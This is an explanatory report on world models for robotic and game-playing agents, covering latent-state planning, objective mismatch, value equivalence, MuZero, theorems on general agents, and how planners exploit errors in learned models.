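# What world models need to work well for AI agents: persistence, physical consistency and long-horizon prediction

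## What is a world model, and how do agents use one?

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions an agent takes in it. A robot can use one to compare several courses of action before it moves. A chess program compares moves in a similar way, but it uses rules that a programmer gave it, while a world model has to learn the rules of its environment from recorded experience, most often video.

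*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model's predictions to change correctly when the robot's action changes and to help the robot decide what to do, so a system that only generates plausible future video does not qualify. Agents that work on web pages, software interfaces or code can also use world models, as *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, but this report covers physical and spatial environments.

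The idea predates machine learning. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time to guide decisions. According to the psychology paper *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and gears that predicts tides without looking like the earth, the moon or the sea. Computer scientists took up the idea around 1990. Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, described two interacting neural networks, one to model the environment and one to control the agent. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, a design in which the agent learns alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. The abstract of *Dyna, an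 Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* refers to "ofttimes incorrect world models". Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, revived the approach for camera-like images, with an agent that practised inside a learned imitation of a video game and then played the real one.

### States, observations and actions

Suppose someone asks a household robot for a mug. The mug is in a cupboard whose door was open when the robot passed it a minute ago. The door has since swung shut, and the robot is across the kitchen with its camera pointing at the sink.

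The *state* is everything about the kitchen at this moment that affects what happens next: where the mug, the doors and the robot's arm are, how fast each is moving, how heavy the mug is. An *observation* is what the robot senses at one moment, here a camera image. An *action* is a command such as "move the gripper two centimetres forward". A *policy* is the rule or network that chooses actions. In the notation of Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, the policy is π(aₜ | sₜ), the probability of taking action a in state s at time t. The environment's own behaviour is the *transition model*,

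p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the action. A world model is a learned approximation to this function. It deals in probabilities because the same nudge to a mug may slide it or tip it over, depending on details that no sensor picked up.

A camera image captures only part of the state. It shows the surfaces facing the lens at one instant, but not what is behind the robot or a door, how heavy anything is, or how fast it is moving. Even a toy problem can hide part of the state. To balance a pole on a moving cart, a controller needs four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and its rate of change. In a version that Schmidhuber posed in 1990, described in cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov*, the controller receives only the position and the angle, and must work out the two missing speeds from how the readings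 change. Two or three recent readings are enough for that, but they don't help with the mug, which last appeared in an image a minute ago.

The standard name for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. It adds to the transition model an observation model, O(oₜ | sₜ), the probability of receiving a given image in a given state. An agent that cannot read off the state can still keep a *belief*, a probability for each state the world might be in. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the rule for updating it:

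new belief in s ∝ O(oₜ | s) × Σ p(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) × old belief in s′,

where the sum runs over all previous states s′. In words: carry the old belief forward through the transition model, weight each state by how well it explains the new image, and rescale so that the total is one. Say the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that the mug is in the left cupboard and 0.2 that it is in the right. It opens the left one, and its detector, which misses a visible mug one time in ten, reports nothing. The left cupboard's weight falls to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 while the right keeps 0.2, so after rescaling the probabilities are about 0.29 and 0.71.

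Nobody can carry out that sum over every possible arrangement of a kitchen, so learned models keep a summary called a *latent state*, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the observations. In the design that Oh uses as a template, the model also carries a running summary, which it recomputes at each step from the previous summary, the previous latent state and the previous action. This running summary can retain information about a cupboard that has left the image, if the network has learned to keep it.

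### One planning cycle

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent world model with two equations. An encoder Φ maps the observation to a latent state, zₜ = Φ(oₜ), and a predictor f advances that state given an action, zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ). Training uses recorded triples of image, action and next image, and adjusts f until its output is close to the encoding of the actual next image. Planning uses the same f to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given start to a given goal.

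Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports the whole procedure on real robot arms. The researchers trained an action-conditioned predictor on under 62 hours of video of one type of arm, then ran it in two laboratories that do not appear in that video. A person gives the robot a picture of the goal. After that, in the runs for which the researchers published timings, one cycle goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into latent states.
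2. The planner draws 800 candidate plans at random. An action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens.
3. The model rolls each candidate out, predicting the latent state that would follow. For a plan of several steps, it takes each prediction as the starting point for the next.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between the latent state at the end of its rollout and the latent state of the goal picture. It draws a new batch near the best scorers, and refines the plan in this way ten times.
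5. The arm executes the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle begins again.

In *model-predictive control*, the planner works out H steps, the robot carries out only the first few, and then it observes the scene again and replans. Prediction errors grow along a rollout, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, so each new plan starts from a fresh image instead of a prediction. This is closed-loop control, whereas running the whole plan without observing again would be open-loop control.

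The arms placed a cup where the goal picture showed it in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. Octo, a policy that goes straight from images to actions, managed 15% and 10%. The 80% and 65% are good results for a model working in unfamiliar rooms, but people had made the planning much easier by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. Moving greedily toward the next picture was then enough, so the planner looked only one step ahead in the timed runs. *V-JEPA 2* lists pick-and-place without such pictures among the tasks that need longer planning, and the robot in the kitchen has no picture of the inside of the closed cupboard.

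Planners differ mostly in how they search for good actions. The most common sampling method is the *cross-entropy method*, which draws many action sequences, keeps the best few, and centres the next draw on those. For DINO-WM, a latent world model that many later studies build on, the usual settings for a block-pushing task are 30 rounds of 300 sequences, with the best 30 kept each time. That is 9,000 rollouts for one plan, according to Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*. *Gradient search* starts from one sequence and improves it. Because the model is differentiable, the planner can compute how a small change in each action would alter the final distance to the goal, and adjust all the actions to reduce it. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) refined plans this way through a chain of learned models in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*.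 Agrawal and colleagues found that gradient search, with a world model fine-tuned to suit it, matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

The choice of search method affects results enough to make world models hard to compare. Yin and colleagues tested three published world models on three simulated tasks and changed only how the planner draws its samples, keeping the models, scoring and number of rollouts the same. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so more than half of the original failures were avoidable without changing the models. A planning success rate therefore measures the model and planner together, even when it is quoted as a score for the model.

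### Three uses, three sets of demands

When an agent chooses actions at decision time, as in the cycle above, its world model needs to be fast and to rank candidate actions well. The predictions can be imperfect as long as the best candidate ranks first, and the next camera image will correct much of the error. Speed matters because the robot waits while the planner works. *V-JEPA 2* needed 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that the same researchers adapted to the arm, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many samples. At that rate, a single pick-and-place would take more than an hour.

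A developer can also train a policy inside the model. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a shooting game, trained one network to compress each frame to 64 numbers, and trained a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to dodge fireballs entirely within those predictions. In the real game it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counts as solving the task. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which applies this approach to Minecraft. Its world model learned the game from recordings. Its policy first imitated the recorded players, then improved by trial and error inside the model's rollouts. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do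 it without playing the game during training.

Training a policy inside a world model demands more of the model than planning with it does. No new camera images are available to correct a rollout, and the model must also predict rewards. The policy will seek out any situation where predicted rewards are high, including situations the recordings never covered. Some of Ha and Schmidhuber's early controllers learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all, which did not work in the real game. However, slow predictions only lengthen training, since the robot or player does not have to wait for a search before acting.

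Planning and policy can overlap. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one network both to propose actions directly and to predict their results. Its planner therefore scores a few sensible proposals, whereas the cross-entropy method starts with random ones. Compared with earlier models of its type, LeWAM raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on goals 100 steps away.

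The remaining use is to test policies and generate extra training data. A team with ten versions of a robot policy can run all of them in the model and try only the most promising on the real robot. Hou and colleagues count both testing and data generation among the main reasons roboticists want world models. For testing, the model has to predict failures as accurately as successes, because a simulated kitchen in which every grasp holds will make a clumsy policy look as good as a careful one. For training data, each recorded action has to match the motion in the accompanying video, because a mismatch teaches the policy something false, however good the video looks.

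### The main families

*Recurrent latent models* compress each image into a latent state and carry a summary of the past from step to step. The earlier Dreamer systems are the best-known examples. Dreamer 4 replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, so it can access past frames directly.

*Joint-embedding predictive architectures*, or JEPAs, also predict latent states, but they don't learn to turn those states back into images. As a result, the encoder can learn to give every image the same latent state, which is easy to predict but contains no information about the image. *LeWorldModel* (2026) prevents this by pushing the latent states toward a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which keeps them spread out. It can still plan only over short horizons.

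*Action-conditioned video generators* predict the future frames themselves, given the actions. Examples include Cosmos and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. These models can learn from abundant internet video, and anyone can inspect their output by watching it, but they are expensive to run.

*Models with explicit 3D state* store the scene as geometry. World Labs' Marble represents a place with a cloud of small coloured blobs for rendering and solid surfaces that a physics engine can use to compute collisions. This geometry keeps a cupboard in place when the camera turns away, but it does not by itself predict how the door will swing. Researchers still disagree about which of these things a model should predict.

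### What fetching the mug requires

The current image contains no sign of the mug, so the model must keep representing the mug, the cupboard and the route between them while they are out of view. This property is called persistence. The robot passed the cupboard a minute ago, which is a long time by the standards of current training. The robot model in *V-JEPA 2* learned from four-second clips at four frames a second, and at that rate a minute is 240 frames.

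A world model has to predict what happens when objects touch. When a robot's gripper closes on a mug's handle, the mug may come along, rotate, or knock into the glass next to it, depending on differences of a few millimetres. The model's predictions also have to match how solid objects behave, so the mug cannot pass through a shelf or vanish when the gripper covers it.

The prediction also has to depend on the action. If the planner compares pulling the cupboard door with pushing it, the model must predict that the door opens when pulled and stays shut when pushed. In recordings of people in kitchens, almost every door opens, because people pull the doors that need pulling. A model trained on these recordings could learn that doors open whenever a hand approaches. It could then score well on similar video but be no help in choosing between pulling and pushing.

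Finally, the model has to stay accurate over many steps, such as crossing the room, opening the door, reaching in and closing the gripper. In a rollout, each prediction depends on the ones before it. Frequent replanning helps because each new image replaces a prediction with an observation. It doesn't help with the memory problem, because another image of the sink contains no information about the mug.

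## How accurate must a world model be for planning?

A planner compares actions, so above all it needs the world model to rank them correctly. Suppose a robot can pick up a mug by the handle, which is worth 10 points, or by the rim, which is worth 8. Model A predicts 8.9 for the handle and 9.1 for the rim. Both predictions are off by only 1.1, but a planner using Model A chooses the rim. Model B predicts 15 for the handle and 13 for the rim. Both predictions are 5 too high, so the errors cancel when the planner compares them, and it chooses the handle.

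Accuracy still helps. The two grasps differ by 2 points, so a model whose errors were all below 1 could not reverse their order, and Model A is just over that limit. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove the general rule. If a planner carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost, then

true cost of the chosen plan − true cost of the best plan ≤ 2 × largest error in predicted cost,

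where the largest error is the worst one among all the plans the planner considers. The factor of two covers the case where the model makes a bad plan look cheaper than it is and a good plan look dearer. In the mug example, the rule allows Model A a loss of up to 2.2 points, and the actual loss is 2. It allows Model B a loss of up to 10, and the actual loss is zero. Small errors on every candidate guarantee a good choice, but large errors don't guarantee a bad one.

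Training usually reduces the average error over recorded data instead, and that average includes many details that don't matter to the choice. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that irrelevant detail can reverse a decision, and a made-up example shows how. Suppose each action has one outcome that matters, success or failure, and nine that don't, such as whether each of nine lights flickers. The better action succeeds 80% of the time, and each light then flickers 40% of the time. The worse action succeeds 60% of the time, and each light then flickers 50% of the time. A crude model has only one probability per action for all ten outcomes. The best fit is their average, which is 0.44 for the better action and 0.51 for the worse one, so the planner chooses the worse one. Real networks are far less limited, but their capacity is finite, and most of a camera image has nothing to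 do with the grasp.

### Prediction error and success in experiments

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train a model to maximise likelihood, the probability it gives to what actually happened next, but then use it to earn a reward that played no part in the training. The researchers examined 1,000 models of a pole-balancing task and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On recordings of expert behaviour, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data from the whole range of states, this trend disappeared. The researchers also adjusted the last layer of one pole-balancing model, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce its reward without reducing its likelihood. Its reward fell from 176 to 98, while its likelihood rose slightly. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based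 Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys proposed remedies.

Those models predicted a handful of numbers, such as angles and speeds. Latent world models that learn from images have the same problem. You et al. trained three copies of one model on a block-pushing task, changing only the random seed. The copies had similar prediction losses on held-out data (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs on this task and a navigation task, the rank correlation between prediction loss and success was 0.024, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. When the researchers instead measured accuracy on the states that the planner's candidate actions lead to, the correlation was 0.62. These figures are rough because there were only three seeds per setting, and choosing models by the second measure did not beat choosing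 them by success.

A reproduction of LeWorldModel, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), compared three checkpoints (saved versions) of the model with one-step errors that varied sevenfold. Lower error went with better planning for nearby goals, but the two most accurate checkpoints did worse than random actions for distant ones. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that during a single training run on a simulated moon landing, prediction error can keep falling while the planner's results rise, peak and collapse. Two earlier versions of that paper claimed that a score computed without running the planner could identify the good checkpoints.

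*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested directly whether models rank candidate actions correctly, using candidates scripted in advance. In a block-pushing task, the models ranked a best candidate first in 2.43% of cases, compared with 5.8% expected from random ordering. In a robot-arm task, they never ranked a best candidate first. Planners normally refine their candidates as they go, so the result may not apply to ordinary use. Prediction errors may also not be the only cause, because the ranking depends on how well distance between latent states measures distance from the goal.

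*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) separates how much error a model has from where the error is, which none of the above does. It uses a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, such as a colour and the position of a wandering object, do not. The researchers started from a perfect model and added noise to one group or the other. Two of the noisy models had total errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes when the noise was on irrelevant numbers, as often as with the perfect model, and in 37% when it was mostly on relevant ones.

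Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with error on the six relevant numbers. Even noise in those six numbers did no harm when it was too small to move the predicted agent or key into the wrong cell, just as errors below 1 could not have reversed the two grasps. However, 48 of the models had artificial noise, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven that had learned from data.

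A model can be accurate almost everywhere and still be useless for planning because it gets one rare event wrong. Another learned model was trained on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent picked up the key, the model predicted 0.19 for "carrying", and a rollout needs at least 0.5 to open the door. Every plan that went through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Common measures of video quality are also averages, and *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes the same mismatch when they are used to score world models.

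### Value equivalence

If only some errors matter, a developer could train the model to avoid only those. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines exactly what such a model must get right.

The *value* of a state, v(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less. Many planning methods compute values by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

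T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

It takes the reward r for the next action A and adds the value of the state S′ that follows, multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The E means an average over the actions that the policy π might choose and the states that might result. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, so it gives its own version of the update, T̃_π v. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V, if

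T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose a robot pulls open a cupboard door that stops at 80 degrees half the time and at 100 degrees the other half, and the robot can reach in equally well either way. A model that always predicts 80 degrees is wrong half the time, but its Bellman updates are exactly right, so the error doesn't make any plan for fetching the mug worse. If the robot must also squeeze past the open door, the angle affects the value, and the model is no longer value-equivalent.

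Each added policy or value function can rule out more wrong models. In a world with ten states and four actions, 360 independent numbers specify the transition probabilities. If the rewards are known and the policies together cover all four actions, Grimm and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit on how many of those numbers can remain undetermined. Each additional independent value function lowers that limit by 40. With ten such functions, the limit is zero and only the true model is left.

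Value equivalence is most useful when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it favors a compromise across all possible uses. In their tests on two grid-based tasks and pole-balancing, value-equivalent training mostly outperformed likelihood training, especially when they restricted the model's capacity.

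### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known model of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions. One turns the observations so far into a latent state. Another takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third reads a policy and a value from any latent state. To train them, the researchers take a recorded stretch of play, feed in the actions that the agent really took, roll the model forward five steps, and add up the errors:

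loss = Σₖ [ error in reward + error in value + error in policy ] + c‖θ‖².

The target for the reward is the reward the agent received. The target for the value is the final result of the game or, in Atari games, the rewards of the next several steps plus an estimate of what follows. The target for the policy is the move probabilities from a tree search. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Nothing in the loss compares the latent state with the board or the screen, so the model can drop anything that doesn't help predict the reward, value or policy.

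MuZero, which plans with a learned model, matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, extra search soon stopped improving performance, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate there.

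The loss pushes the model toward value equivalence but doesn't guarantee it. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained agents on pole-balancing, a moon-landing task and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted values almost perfectly for the next few steps but less accurately further ahead, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. Their predictions were worse still for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to guide the search toward promising moves, which also keeps the search where the model is accurate. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and estimated values from random rollouts inside the model, planning failed completely in the moon-landing task and Breakout.

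A new goal usually calls for behaviour the agent has not tried, which is where this kind of model is weakest. It may also depend on facts that the model never had to represent. For example, Wang and colleagues tested two models in a grid world, one with noise on the colour and one with noise on another number, both irrelevant to the task. Both models reached the goal 97% of the time. Then, without changing either model, they changed the task so that the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a trap. The model with the noisy colour fell to 82% while the other stayed at 97%, even though the noisy-colour model had a slightly lower total error.

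### Why a general agent needs an accurate model

An agent with many goals has less room for error in its world model than an agent with one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by proving that any agent good enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, whether or not anyone gave it a world model.

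The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. (A real kitchen fails this last condition, since nothing the robot does will unbreak a mug.) The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

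|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.1 for a transition with a true probability of 0.5. At depth 401, it is at most 0.05. Accuracy therefore has to rise with the length of the tasks an agent can handle, and also with its success rate. The bound is loose for rare events. At depth 101, it allows an error of about 0.02 for a transition with a probability of 0.01, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

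The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and watching which half it pursues. For example, a cupboard might have a sticky latch that opens on 70% of pulls. The agent must pull the door ten times, closing it after each pull, and commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is 3, a good agent bets on "more than 3". As r increases, it eventually switches to "at most r", and an ideal agent switches at r = 7, the median number of openings. A switch at 7 implies that the latch opens on roughly 65% to 74% of pulls. With 100 pulls, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens the range. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole transition model from the agent's behaviour alone.

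Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because each one failed completely at some goals. The recovered models still had low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not hold for goals of depth one. An agent that only has to reach a state on its next step needs to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind. Model B is an example of a model that would suit such an agent, because its ranking was right even though its numbers were far off. In longer tasks the sizes of the probabilities matter, because the agent has to compare the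 probabilities of different sequences of events.

It is less clear how far this applies to robots, because a robot sees only part of the state. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about things it cannot observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem in that direction and also shows that long goals made from only two subgoals are enough. A separate 2024 theorem shows that agents that must adapt to changed environments also need causal knowledge.

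The theorem also leaves open whether a robot needs a separate world model, because it proves that the agent's policy contains the information but not that the agent uses it to plan. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy. Richens and colleagues reply that a general agent cannot avoid learning how its world works, so developers may as well build the model explicitly and benefit from planning with it. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but a large policy trained without a separate world model could satisfy the theorem equally well.

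The theorem also doesn't require a model of everything. The proof derives each transition's probability from goals that involve that transition, so an agent that is competent only at goals about mugs and cupboards need not have learned how the curtains move.

### Narrow and broad models

A developer who knows the task in advance can save a lot of capacity with a narrow model, as MuZero does. But narrowing a model is difficult. Wang and colleagues trained a network for accuracy on only the six of twelve numbers that were relevant to the task. It predicted those six more accurately than any of their other learned models, but the agent reached the goal in only 4% of episodes, compared with 75% for a network trained on all twelve. The narrow network's rollouts had drifted into states unlike any in its training data. When training instead gave extra weight to the moments when the agent picks up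 the key or opens the door, the agent succeeded in 79% of episodes, though the gain over 75% is within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate from data which numbers matter, but failed.

The case for a broad model is that nobody knows what the next task will depend on. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the variety of physical experience in the training data limits how well a model generalises, and that only internet images, video and text currently offer enough variety. Even so, the model it proposes discards lighting, texture and background clutter, and keeps what physical reasoning and control require. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise does not expect a world model to capture every aspect of the environment. He and colleagues suggest that training a model to reconstruct images might help it generalise when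 data are scarce, because images contain much more information than rewards, but they did not test this.

A robot that packs the same boxes every day may only ever need a narrow model. A household robot, however, can be asked to do new tasks. While it only puts away empty mugs, it doesn't need to predict how liquid moves, and tests on that task won't reveal that it can't. This will become a problem the first time someone asks it to bring a full cup of coffee.

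## What happens when a planner searches an imperfect model?

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. That prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its reward. The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to find a bad one whose reward the model greatly overestimates. Researchers call choosing such a plan *model exploitation*.

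A made-up example shows how extra search can lead to a worse plan. Suppose a robot can reach into a cupboard in familiar ways, which all have a true penalty of 10 points, or in odd ways, which all have a true penalty of 15. The model predicts these penalties with random, normally distributed errors. Their standard deviation is 1 point for familiar plans and 3 for odd ones, because the recordings contain few odd ones. If the planner tries ten plans of each kind, the lowest predicted penalty is about 8.5 for familiar plans and 10.4 for odd ones, so it usually chooses a familiar plan. If it tries 1,000 of each with the same model, the lowest predicted penalties are about 6.8 and 5.3, so it usually chooses an odd plan, whose true penalty is 5 points higher.

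*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that planning inside a learned model "actively searches for model errors". Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers found such an error when they learned to stop the simulated monsters from firing.

Gradient search is especially prone to exploitation, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, use a short equation to explain why. For a plan a, they write

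C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a),

where ε is the model's *optimism*, the amount by which it underestimates the cost. To lower the predicted cost, gradient search changes the actions in the direction

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a),

where ∇ stands for the rate of change as the actions change. The first term on the right makes the plan better. The second makes the model more wrong in the plan's favour. If the model is equally optimistic about every plan, the second term is zero and the search is unaffected, just as Model B's errors cancelled when the planner compared two grasps. But even a small error can have a steep gradient if it changes sharply from one plan to the next.

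### Exploitation in a maze

Liu and colleagues measured both terms with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Its world model, H-JEPA, plans at several timescales, and they kept its weights fixed throughout. They saved the full simulator state at 720 moments, stopped the gradient search after different numbers of steps, and executed each resulting plan from the same saved state. They then compared the robot's final distance from its target with the distance the model had predicted, measuring both as squared distances between latent states.

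The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 search steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Over those 90 steps, the predicted error fell from about 17 to about 7, so optimism, the gap between the true and predicted errors, rose from 8.6 to 16.7. The last 80 steps lowered the predicted error without bringing the robot any closer to its target.

The researchers also tested whether the model could still be used to tell good plans from bad ones. At 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources: finished gradient searches, recordings that began in similar states, and a network that proposes plans for a given goal. Choosing at random would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

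| Source of plans | Rank correlation of predicted and true error | Model chose the best plan | True error of chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked recorded actions and learned proposals better than chance, but it ranked optimised plans no better than chance. Part of that drop may be because eight results of the same search may differ little in quality. That would not explain why the model's optimism was about ten times higher for optimised plans. The recorded actions were easiest to rank but led to the worst choices, because the researchers had matched them to the robot's starting state and not to its goal.

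Gradient search was also unreliable from run to run. Three runs on the same 50 maze tasks, with different random starting plans, solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them, and 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run. Giving the lowest level of the search five times as many starting plans did not raise the average, which was 70%. The model was evidently good enough for most of these tasks, but a single search often missed the plans that worked.

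### Proposing plans and judging them

CriticJEPA uses the world model mainly to judge plans that come from elsewhere:

1. A proposal network takes the current state and the goal and generates a batch of complete plans. To train it, the researchers cut segments out of recorded movement and treated whatever state the robot had reached as its goal.
2. In one version of the method, gradient search then refines every plan for a few steps. A penalty on the distance from the original proposal keeps the changes small.
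3. The world model rolls out all the plans, and the planner takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

H-JEPA's own gradient search solved 67.6% of the maze tasks and used 131 trillion computing operations per episode. Using the world model to compare proposals, without refining them, solved 78.7% with 1.6 trillion operations, and five steps of refinement raised this to 89.1% with 5.1 trillion. Carrying out a single proposal without comparing it to others solved only 44.7%, so comparing proposals with the world model helped considerably. In a test on one of the models, success rose from 84.0% to 94.7% with two refinement steps but fell to 90.7% with twenty.

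The world model mattered less in some other tasks. When a simulated arm had to move a cube, a single proposal from the proposal network succeeded every time, while gradient search succeeded about 49% of the time. The network was already a good policy for that task, so the world model could not improve on it.

*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also replaces H-JEPA's search with learned proposals, but its training lowers the predicted cost of the best proposal while keeping at least one proposal close to what the recorded expert did. Lowering predicted cost alone could teach the proposal network to exploit the model's errors, as search does.

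The block-pushing results show that predicted cost can be misleading. The median predicted cost was 215.0 for an expert's recorded actions, 73.7 for the learned proposals and 16.9 for gradient search. If these predictions were right, search should have succeeded much more often than the proposals. It succeeded in 42% of 150 tasks and the proposals in 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Having several proposals to choose from also helped, with success rising from 18.7% with one proposal to 38.7% with four. Choosing among 32 random plans never succeeded.

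Across 30 H-JEPA models, WARP-JEPA ran 9.6 to 18.8 times faster than gradient search on long tasks and raised success by up to 33.3 percentage points. With three-level models in the maze, WARP-JEPA and CriticJEPA each gained about 22 points over gradient search. The two papers differ on refinement. Li and colleagues found no reliable benefit from five extra gradient steps, which helped slightly on the first 150 tasks and hurt slightly on 200 new ones. This may be because their steps had no penalty for leaving the original proposal. A better planner also cannot fix a bad model, as every planner failed almost every time with a four-level model of block-pushing whose top level moves in jumps too long to capture contact.

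Planners that sample plans exploit models too. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a second, slower level of planning to LeWorldModel and searched it with the cross-entropy method. The search found two-stage plans that appeared to end almost exactly at the goal, with an error of 0.011, compared with 0.216 for recorded actions. But the plans' halfway points, which the robot had to aim for first, had an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 for recorded actions. Keeping the search close to recorded actions raised success from 15.3% to 32.7% on goals 75 steps away.

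### Penalties for uncertainty

Staying close to the recordings limits exploitation, but it treats everything unfamiliar as equally risky. A planner could be more selective if it could estimate how reliable each prediction is. That requires separating two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world, like a sticky latch that opens on 70% of pulls however many are recorded. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, such as how a type of latch absent from the recordings behaves. Unlike aleatoric uncertainty, it shrinks with more data.

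The usual way to estimate ignorance is to train an *ensemble*, several copies of a model that differ in their random starting weights and often in their samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is thin. In PETS, an influential method from 2018, each network in the ensemble predicts a bell-shaped distribution over next states. The width of that distribution represents uncertainty due to chance, while differences between the networks' predictions represent uncertainty due to ignorance. The planner evaluates a plan by sampling rollouts across the ensemble, as *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) describes.

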